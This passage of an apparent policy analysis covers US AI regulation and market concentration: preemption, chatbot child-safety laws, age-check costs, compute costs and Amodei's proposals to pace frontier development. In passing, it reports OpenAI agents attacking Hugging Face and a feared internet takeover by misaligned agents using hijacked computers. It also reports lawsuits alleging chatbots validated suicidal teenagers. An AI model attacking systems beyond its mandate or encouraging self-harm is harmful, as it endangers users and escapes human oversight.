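The FRONTIER Act, introduced that month, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate deployers and protect children. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill, outlined on 19 November, instead proposed floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones in force. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's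 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Why large developers want preemption

Major technology firms have increasingly lobbied Congress to replace the patchwork of state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). If the patchwork protected these firms from smaller rivals, they should want to keep it.

The industry answers that inconsistent rules hurt everyone. Schruers says that the aim is a harmonised national approach and that small businesses bear particularly heavy costs without one. Large companies could believe this and still act in their own interest. Frontier developers lose sales if state laws discourage the smaller firms that use their models from launching products. A large developer may prefer more profit to a more secure market position, like the leader that fights a costly safety rule even though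 the rule weakens its rivals.

EPIC and its allies think the companies want weaker rules. Butler wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft of the federal bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The ten-year moratorium supports their view, because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. OpenAI's support for audits in both Illinois and Congress is evidence against their view, at least for that company.

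State legislators of both parties worry more about waiting for Congress than about differing state laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, dislikes the patchwork but wants states to keep their powers until a strong federal law exists, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah and former Google employee, would leave catastrophic risks to Congress and let states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He opposes even a three-year freeze on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

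Separating frontier laws from product laws resolves much of the puzzle. Frontier laws apply almost entirely to the largest developers, so those companies have an obvious reason to oppose a patchwork of them. A patchwork of product laws could well hurt small firms more, although nobody has measured by how much. The FRONTIER Act would override some frontier laws and leave most product laws in place. OpenAI and Google would have fewer rules to follow, but a start-up that sells a hiring tool in 20 states would still have to check 20 sets of rules.

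Floor preemption would give large developers less relief. If federal duties matched the strictest state's, developers could follow one standard until a state went further, which is roughly what Butler recommends. If federal duties were weak, states would keep adding their own. CCIA's response to a strict federal floor would be a good test of whether its members mainly want uniform rules or lighter ones.

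## Child-safety and age-verification rules for chatbots

Many state laws on AI products concern children who talk to chatbots and followed a series of deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after developing a romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In May 2025 the judge in the wrongful-death lawsuit rejected the company's free-speech defence and let the case proceed under product-liability law. The case has since settled, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

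In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about reports of chatbots grooming children, supporting suicide and encouraging violence. The recipients included OpenAI, Google and Meta, and makers of specialist companion apps such as Chai and Nomi. This mix may help explain why most of the resulting rules apply to companies of every size.

### The rules in late 2026

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, covers anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to Californians. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts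 to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law has no exemption for small firms.

Hours later Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. Newsom thought the bill could amount to a ban.

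In early 2026, Common Sense Media, the child-advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to both the measure and how the two had proposed it. One of them, Children Now, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes". OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, but legislators built their next bill, SB 1119, on its framework. OpenAI, a leading developer, therefore helped write the bill's starting point, though it did not control what legislators did afterwards.

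Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the office of the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Most of SB 1119's duties begin in July 2027. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases or substantially modifies a chatbot. For a child's account, the operator must by default turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and limit use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

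The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, had complained that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would impose disproportionate costs on them. The bill's July version required both from every operator. The final law requires risk assessments for releases and substantial changes, rather than every year, and lets an operator use one assessment for several comparable chatbots. Audits start by 2029 and normally recur every two years. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt from audits.

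The audit exemption could benefit one of the companies whose chatbots prompted these laws. Character.AI had more than 20 million users in 2025, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but its revenue is probably far below $500 million. If so, it could readmit children and still avoid an independent audit for years.

State legislatures passed more than two dozen child-safety bills on social media and AI in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. A bill that passed in New York builds on the text of AB 1064. Florida's attorney general has proposed requiring chatbot operators to determine every account holder's age, according to Biometric Update's *Florida proposes Safe Screens Act to put age assurance on social media*. California also imposed a four-year ban on toys that contain chatbots and are meant for children under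 16.

The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. It would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 and require operators to verify ages. The first version would have made every chatbot company freeze existing accounts until users proved their age. The Senate Judiciary Committee limited age verification to companion chatbots and approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

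| | Age check | Relief for small firms | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | None, but extra duties towards users known to be minors | None | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| SB 1119 | Rely mainly on a device's age signal, or protect every user as a child | No audits before 2032 if revenue is under $500 million | Up to $5,000 per child for negligence or $15,000 for intentional violations; private suits for actual harm |
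| GUARD Act (not law) | Establish with reasonable certainty that a user is an adult | None in its definition of covered companies | Criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offence |

The full Senate had apparently not voted on the GUARD Act by the end of November, and the bill will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it. The House passed its own child-safety package in June, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

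### How services establish a user's age

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. Methods require different things from the user and the company, and this affects which companies can use them.

**Estimation from behaviour.** A company can train a model to guess a user's age from signs such as the subjects they discuss and the hours they are active. The user doesn't have to do anything. But training the model requires conversations from many users whose ages the company knows, and the model has little data on someone who has just signed up. OpenAI uses this method for ChatGPT. If its system estimates that a user is under 18, it places them in a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*.

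**Facial estimation** software estimates a user's age from a selfie without needing to identify the user. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported an average error of about three years for the best software on one large set of photographs. That is too large to distinguish a 16-year-old from an 18-year-old reliably. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age, with an average size of 3.1 years, a service that admits anyone the software judges to be 18 or over would admit about 30% of 16-year-olds.

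The service could instead admit only people who appear to be at least 25. About 1% of 16-year-olds would then pass, but the software would turn away about 85% of 21-year-olds, who would need to prove their age some other way. Facial estimation therefore saves most adults from showing a document only if the service wrongly admits more underage teenagers.

To verify age with an identity document, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a selfie so that software can check that the document is theirs. This gives an exact date of birth, but it excludes adults without documents, and someone has to protect the sensitive images. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the GUARD Act in committee but raised concerns about data security. A small company can pay a specialist to run the checks, but its customers may be more reluctant to send a passport photograph to an unfamiliar app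 than to Google.

**Signals from devices and app stores.** Under California's AB 1043, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer from 2027 can enter the child's age. The operating system or app store then sends each app the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult), but not the user's name or exact age. App developers have to do little beyond some programming, but the bracket is only as accurate as the age the parent enters. According to the July committee analysis, extending the system to websites would take another bill, AB 1856.

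### What the checks cost

Commercial age checks cost at least $40,000 per 100,000 users, or 40 cents each, according to evidence before the federal trial court in a 2023 case about Texas's age-check requirement for pornography sites. Prices vary by method and volume, so this is only a rough guide to what a chatbot company would pay.

Suppose a service checks each user once a year at 40 cents a check and spends another $30,000 a year on engineering and records. It could instead spend $5 million a year on a behavioural model and pay to check only the 5% of users whose age is doubtful, or rely on device signals and spend $10,000 a year on programming. All of these figures except the 40 cents are assumptions.

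| Method | 100,000 users | Per user | 100 million users | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid check for everyone | $70,000 | 70 cents | $40.03 million | 40 cents |
| Behavioural model, paid checks for 5% | $5.002 million | $50 | $7 million | 7 cents |
| Device signal | $10,000 | 10 cents | $10,000 | 0.01 cents |

If both services earn $5 per user a year and keep 20% as profit, the smaller one makes an annual profit of $100,000. Paid checks would take 70% of that, while the signal would take 10%. The larger one makes $100 million and would lose 40% of it to paid checks, but it can cut that loss to 7% by building its own model.

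The price of a check is not a fixed cost, so the small firm's disadvantage comes mostly from being unable to afford the alternative. In this example, the small firm would pay 70 cents per user and its large competitor 7 cents, a difference of about an eighth of the small firm's revenue. That disadvantage is much larger than those researchers measured for American regulation in general or for European privacy law, but the device signal would nearly eliminate it.

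SB 1119 makes the age signal the standard method, which is a large concession to small operators. If the signal doesn't show a user's age, the operator uses a method from California's social-media law. An operator can also skip age checks and give every user the protections meant for children. That might suit a homework tool, but it would be a bad choice for a companion app, because adults would lose the chatbot's memory and face a two-hour daily limit until the company knew they weren't children.

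The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) could be more expensive. Its examples of acceptable methods include age information from an operating system, but the information must be "derived from a verified form of identification", which would not cover an age that a parent typed into a phone. Because these are only examples, a court might accept other evidence. If it didn't, a small company would have to pay for checks unless Apple, Google and other providers began verifying documents themselves.

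### What companies did

The largest companies have mostly kept their young users and added controls. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI said it would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers', turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if its system detected acute distress. Meta, Snap and Google also introduced protections for teenagers, and xAI launched a children's mode.

Character.AI, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that it would exclude everyone under 18. SB 243 hadn't yet taken effect and wouldn't have required this. The company acted after several lawsuits, so the threat of liability seems a better explanation than the cost of complying with a statute. Either way, a specialist left the market for teenagers while much larger competitors stayed.

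SB 1119 could encourage more small companies to do the same. An operator that excludes children has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, default settings, crisis duties and audits. Excluding children also limits its legal exposure. A negligent violation that affected 5,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $25 million, which would bankrupt most small app companies. So the law may leave teenagers with only a few large providers while having little effect on companion apps for adults.

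Smaller online services in other fields have withdrawn from some places. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi, where a new law required it to check every user's age and get parental consent for minors. Bluesky said its small team couldn't spare the resources. Yet it complied in Britain, where users who declined a check lost only certain features, such as direct messages. This suggests that whether a small service stays depends on the scope of an age check as well as its cost.

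In December 2024, the operator of about 300 small British forums, including one for London cyclists, announced plans to close them before duties under the UK's Online Safety Act began the following March. The operator mainly objected to the paperwork and personal liability. The first duties concerned illegal content, so the announcement is better evidence of the fixed burden of risk assessments than of the burden of age checks. Cases like this show that some small operators would rather leave than comply, but not how many, and announced closures don't always happen.

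### Is it worth protecting small chatbot companies?

Supporters of the rules have a strong reply to the complaint about small firms. They argue that a company that can't protect children shouldn't serve them, just as a restaurant that can't afford refrigeration shouldn't be exempt from food-safety rules. If a companion app can stay in business only by letting suicidal 14-year-olds use it without a crisis protocol, its closure is a benefit of the law, even though the market becomes more concentrated.

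I think this argument is right about basic protections, which small firms can provide fairly cheaply. A referral to a crisis line costs little to programme, and SB 243 has required one from every operator since January 2026. The argument is weaker for expensive duties that may add little safety. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that outside audits don't necessarily protect users better than strong internal evaluations. Its members would have to pay for the audits, but nobody yet has evidence from chatbots either way. Large developers aren't necessarily safer either, since Raine's parents are suing the maker of the most popular chatbot.

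A narrow definition can also protect small firms. SB 243, for example, excludes chatbots used only for customer service and video-game characters that can't discuss sensitive or unrelated topics. The GUARD Act excludes chatbots that can't respond outside a narrow purpose. Most small companies that build legal research tools or hiring software on someone else's model should therefore have no obligations under either.

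But a definition focused on companionship can also favour frontier developers. The revised GUARD Act covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship with the user and either shows affection, has interactions that involve emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a character or sentient being. That plainly describes specialist apps such as Replika, but it may or may not describe ChatGPT, depending on how the chatbot behaves and how a court reads the bill. If general assistants fell outside the definition, a lonely teenager could lose access to Replika and turn to ChatGPT instead.

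California's definition carries less of this risk. According to the committee analysis, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, and TechNet complained that the definition covers productivity assistants that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The broader definition treats competing products more equally, but it burdens more companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that important definitions in the revised GUARD Act remain unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. Companies with lawyers will find that uncertainty easier to manage.

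Shared age signals also have a drawback, because they make small chatbot companies depend on the companies that run operating systems and app stores, chiefly Apple and Google, and Google sells a competing chatbot. Social-media companies have campaigned for app stores to check ages, according to Biometric Update, and they have an interest in moving that work to someone else. Small developers mostly share that interest, since they would otherwise have to buy checks one at a time. A legislature could reduce the dependence by requiring operating systems to give every app the same signal, free and on the same terms.

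### Chatbot products or frontier models?

These rules mainly affect the market for chatbot products. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* cites an estimate that people worldwide use more than 100 companion apps. Some of their makers may leave California or stop admitting teenagers. SB 1119 defines the operator as whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, so a start-up that builds a companion on another company's model must comply, while the frontier developer that supplies the model has no duties for that product.

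Nothing in SB 243, SB 1119 or the GUARD Act makes it harder to train a frontier model. One part of SB 1119 may even reduce an advantage of the largest companies. It bars operators from using personal information gathered from a child through a companion chatbot, except for purposes such as providing the service, keeping users safe and obeying the law. If children's conversations count as personal information, this would seem to prevent an operator from using them to train its next general model. The restriction matters most to companies with the most young users.

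The rules could still affect frontier competition indirectly, because revenue from a successful chatbot can fund the training of new models. Character.AI followed roughly that route and trained its own large models. But in August 2024 Google hired its founders and licensed its technology, and Character.AI turned increasingly to other developers' models. The deal came more than a year before Newsom signed SB 243, so child-safety rules did not cause this change.

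## Computing costs compared with regulation as causes of concentration

Three young AI companies, Character.AI, Inflection AI and Adept, each lost key staff to a technology giant in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's employees in a deal that included a $650 million licence, and Amazon made a similar deal with Adept. Korinek and Vipra (2024) suggest in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the rising cost of training models played an important part in these deals. At the time, no American or European law imposed safety duties on frontier developers.

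If costs alone can force companies like these to stop competing, safety rules may add little to the concentration that would exist anyway. How much they add depends on how large the cost barrier is and how well it protects the leading companies from competitors.

### What it costs to compete

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts more recent estimates from Epoch AI. By July 2026 the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

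The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model, because developers also pay for experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, less than 10% of it on the final runs of released models. A newcomer with $500 million could have paid for those runs, but not for the research OpenAI needed to design them.

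Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about a 90-fold increase in the annual rate. The 2026 figure includes the cost of answering customers' queries, so a newcomer would not need that much before its first sale. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

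Much of this money goes to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected AI capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion in the first quarter and projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. These totals exaggerate the barrier to training a frontier model, because most AI computing probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI. The price of a single large data centre is a better guide. One that draws a gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

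### Chips, power and cloud partners

Even a newcomer with enough money may struggle to get chips, because of supply bottlenecks that frontier safety laws did not cause. One company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins an accelerator's processor to its memory, and three firms make all of the memory. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, Akimitsu calculates 4,174 for the memory and 8,100 for the packaging, both far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

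Electricity is also scarce. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. Companies that secured their electricity early therefore have an advantage, and public limits on data centres could increase it.

Companies that book computing years ahead also pay less for it. Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in the third quarter and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which it said costs "significantly more" than its long-term contracts. A start-up that can't promise to pay a supplier for ten years may have to pay the higher price for all its computing.

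Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, this sum is nearly seven times the company's cash and short-term investments. It owes about $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit (the former xAI) and about $110 billion to Amazon.

Such partnerships lower the barrier by letting a developer rent data centres instead of building them. But two of those three suppliers are also among Anthropic's main competitors. Korinek and Vipra warned of the same problem at OpenAI, when Microsoft was both its exclusive cloud provider and a developer of competing models. A supplier has a reason to keep supplying because it earns money from the developer's success, but the developer would find it hard to replace the supplier if it stopped.

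### Why high fixed costs leave room for few firms

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts: a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt the model to each use, and a relatively low cost to answer each query. This gives the developer economies of scale, because it can spread the training cost over more customers as it grows. It also has economies of scope, because one model can check code, edit a letter and plan a holiday.

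A simple calculation shows how these costs limit the number of developers. If all of them are the same size, then

maximum number of developers = market revenue × margin after running costs ÷ fixed cost of each developer

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year, developers keep half of that after paying the cost of answering queries, and each developer has fixed costs of $10 billion a year. The market can then support five developers. If fixed costs triple, it can support three developers if revenue doubles, or six if revenue quadruples.

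The number of developers therefore depends on whether the market or the cost of competing grows faster, and Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that either could. Anthropic's accounts suggest that revenue has recently grown faster than computing costs. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue was about 13 times that of the same period a year earlier, while its computing expenses were about four times as high, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Anthropic probably took some of that revenue from competitors, though, so the whole market may have grown more slowly.

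Other forces could still push the market towards a single dominant developer. Customers tend to stay with the product they know. Developers can use conversations with customers to improve their models, and they use their best models to write code for the next ones, so a leading developer may extend its lead. In the mathematical model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the market moves towards a natural monopoly once the feedback from data becomes strong enough relative to how quickly data goes out of date.

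Chatbots lack the network effects that helped social media companies dominate, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. The benefit of extra data can also shrink as a developer collects more, which helps its rivals catch up. Open-weight models let companies build on expensive training that someone else has paid for.

### Concentration before and after the first laws

If frontier safety laws were the main cause of concentration, the concentration should have appeared after they took effect. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

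The market was already highly concentrated at the end of 2023. OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI's models, had 30%. Google was third with 7%. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 2,470, or 4,810 if OpenAI and Microsoft count as one supplier.

Competition then increased, still before the laws and without regulators doing anything to cause it. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers. Elon Musk's xAI, a very well-funded newcomer, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, in the same year that costs drove out Inflection and Adept.

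The evidence from after the laws took effect is more limited. In July 2026 the largest developer had 19% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, and Akimitsu calculates an HHI of about 1,150. This is much lower than the 2023 figure, but the two figures measure different things. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, and its data exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

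Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter activity, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A newcomer can win many users with a cheap model and still earn too little to pay for developing its next one.

Akimitsu also calculates a concentration index from the number of notable models each developer releases. The index stayed near 500 from 2022 to 2026, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size, and did not jump when the laws arrived. The number of models fell from 164 in 2025 to 23 in the first seven months of 2026. The missing months can't explain so large a drop, and the laws are unlikely to have caused it because they cover only a few companies. The database may not yet include many of the models released in 2026.

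The timing shows that computing costs and an early lead could concentrate the market without safety laws. It is much weaker evidence that the laws have had no effect, because they have been in force for little more than a year, developers may have prepared for them in advance, and the market might have become even more competitive without them.

### How secure are the leaders?

A market can have few leaders without any of them being safe. In 2024 both Anthropic and Google briefly took first place on the leaderboard from OpenAI, which repeatedly released an update soon after losing the top spot. The leading models were also close in quality. The leaderboard converts a gap in ratings into the chance that users will prefer the higher-rated model's answer:

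chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

In November 2024 OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, which gave it a 55% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Its chance against the best model from Anthropic, the fourth-placed developer, was only 58%.

OpenAI's commercial lead has not been secure either. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since reaching an annual rate of $1 billion, while OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold a year after reaching the same level. Anthropic's growth had slowed to about sevenfold a year by the time of that estimate, but it was still gaining on OpenAI.

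Competition seems to have lowered prices too. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in the 20 months after it released GPT-4, though more efficient technology probably explains part of that. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 5% of its second-quarter revenue.

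Open-weight models put further pressure on the leaders. If Townhall's estimate of a four-month lag is right, a leader that stopped improving would soon be competing with equally capable models that anyone can download. But followers that stay four months behind do not displace the leaders, and some may depend on the leaders to keep up. Anthropic says MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

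Followers should be able to skip some of the leaders' failed experiments and so spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. Denain and Wu found some support for this at the Chinese developer MiniMax, where the share was 22.6%, but little at Z.ai, also Chinese, where it was 12.3%. They consider three companies too few to settle the question.

The group of leading developers has changed much less than the ranking within it. Epoch AI identifies OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the former xAI as the five developers with the most computing power in late 2025, and all five were already prominent in 2024. Mistral, Europe's best-known entrant, is not among them, although it had backing from Microsoft and Nvidia. This record is good evidence that the leaders can overtake one another, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could join them now. Anthropic's yearly computing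 bill is now running at about 90 times what it was when Musk founded xAI in 2023, which suggests that entry has become much more expensive.

### A compliance bill beside a computing budget

The earlier estimate of a large developer's costs under the FRONTIER Act was $10 million a year, with $50 million as an expensive case. Both figures rest on assumptions but are useful for judging the size of the regulatory barrier. The table compares them with a year's spending on research computing at three developers and with Anthropic's total computing bill.

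| Developer | Yearly computing | $10 million compliance bill | $50 million compliance bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | About $40 billion, including customers' queries | 0.025% | 0.125% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.2% | 1% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 4.6% | 23% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 7.1% | 35% |

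For a company trying to match the leaders, compliance adds little to an already huge cost. It could still push out a developer that was only just breaking even. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market, five developers exactly cover their fixed costs, so a rule with a $50 million compliance cost would leave room for only four. But if the market were 1% larger, all five could cover the added cost. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, so a margin that narrow is unlikely to determine for long which developers can compete.

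### Where rules could matter more than computing

The same bill would take a much larger share of the budget at companies below the frontier. MiniMax would have to give up 7% of its research computing to pay $10 million. If its budget were growing fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has been, the cut would set it back by less than three weeks. A $50 million bill, however, would be a serious burden.

Size thresholds would probably exempt a company like MiniMax. At the rate in the table, it would spend about $420 million on research computing in three years, and the FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI. The EU AI Act has no size test, so such a company could be subject to all of the Act's requirements if it offered Europeans a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

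Companies that build products on other developers' models pay for computing as they use it, so they face no comparable computing barrier. The argument that computing costs would concentrate the industry even without regulation therefore barely applies to chatbots or hiring tools.

Approval rules could also cost frontier challengers far more than audits do. The bill that would send powerful models to the National Security Agency allows up to 60 days of review. A challenger that spends $1.2 billion a year would spend about $200 million in that time, or 20 times the $10 million compliance cost. Some of that money could fund further research during the wait, but unlike an established developer, the challenger might have nothing to sell.

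Liability could be just as expensive, since a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion judgment has an expected cost of $100 million. Ordinary liability should still burden the leaders most. But it would become another fixed cost if a law made every developer buy $10 billion of insurance before releasing a model and insurers charged each of them $100 million. The premium would be 0.25% of Anthropic's yearly computing bill and 8% of the challenger's entire budget.

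## Limits on data centres and agreed slowdowns

A company that can raise the money for audit fees and insurance premiums can keep growing. A cap limits how much anyone may build or how fast anyone may improve, so a challenger can't get past it by raising more money. It also makes existing capacity scarce, so the owners can charge more for it. A tight enough cap can keep firms in the same rank order they held when it began.

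Suppose a leading cloud company has 10 gigawatts of data centres, a challenger has 1, and each plans to add 2. Without a moratorium, the leader would end up four times as large as the challenger (12 to 3). If a moratorium stops all construction, the leader remains ten times as large. Both companies lose 2 gigawatts of planned capacity, but scarcity also raises the rents they can charge for existing capacity. If each gigawatt would otherwise earn $1 billion a year in profit, the leader would need $1.2 billion per gigawatt to make up for its lost expansion, while the challenger would need $3 billion.

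### Data-centre moratoria

Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests in November 2026. A local limit is still a much weaker cap than the one in the example, because a company blocked in one county can build in another. Moving still takes time and money. A company with a dozen possible sites can switch to another, while a small cloud provider with a single site may lose its only project.

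Governor Abbott's halt to new permits in Texas matters more because so much construction was under way there. It exempts data centres that supply their own power. This addresses the complaint about utility bills but does little about environmental harm, which more people raised in the August survey. The exemption probably favours rich companies. If a power plant for a one-gigawatt site cost $2 billion, it would add about 5% to the $38 billion cost of building and equipping the site. A company that can finance the data centre can probably finance the plant too. The exemption would be much less useful to a smaller company that had planned to rent space and buy electricity from the grid.

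Moratoria also block construction by the hyperscalers, which have the most planned. Higher rents on their existing buildings might make up for this, depending on how much growth they lose, which nobody seems to have measured.

The best indirect evidence of whom these limits hurt is the premium Anthropic paid when it ran short of computing in the third quarter. Scarcity hurts companies that rent their computing, including leading developers such as Anthropic, and helps those that own it. A long moratorium could therefore strengthen Google against Anthropic as well as against start-ups. The Cato Institute's worry about small and mid-size businesses is still reasonable, because they rent too and can't sign ten-year contracts to secure a supply.

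### Amodei's two essays

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, by agreement among developers or by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

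He proposed that each frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not ask companies to stop training models. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he compared an international speed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought such a limit barely possible.

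Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This matters for entrenchment because a plan that preserves the leading companies' advantage also keeps them in the lead.

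On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned from agreements to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five elements for a federal law. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before they train a new model, use it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The other two elements would control the pace directly, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

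The first is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. The second is a set of safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability. An agency could block a developer from training or deploying a model that was too capable for its safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computation, according to the conservative website Hot Air, which is hostile to the plan.

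Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, with an exception for safety research. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

How much does a waiting period slow a developer down? It can go on working with its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given it:

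time lost = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait sets the developer back 25 days, and a 14-day wait sets it back less than five. If the new model makes research three times as fast, the setbacks are 50 days and about nine. So the rule has more effect as self-improvement gets stronger, which fits Amodei's comparison of it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The calculation also helps explain why Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. Representative Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*).

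### The antitrust problem

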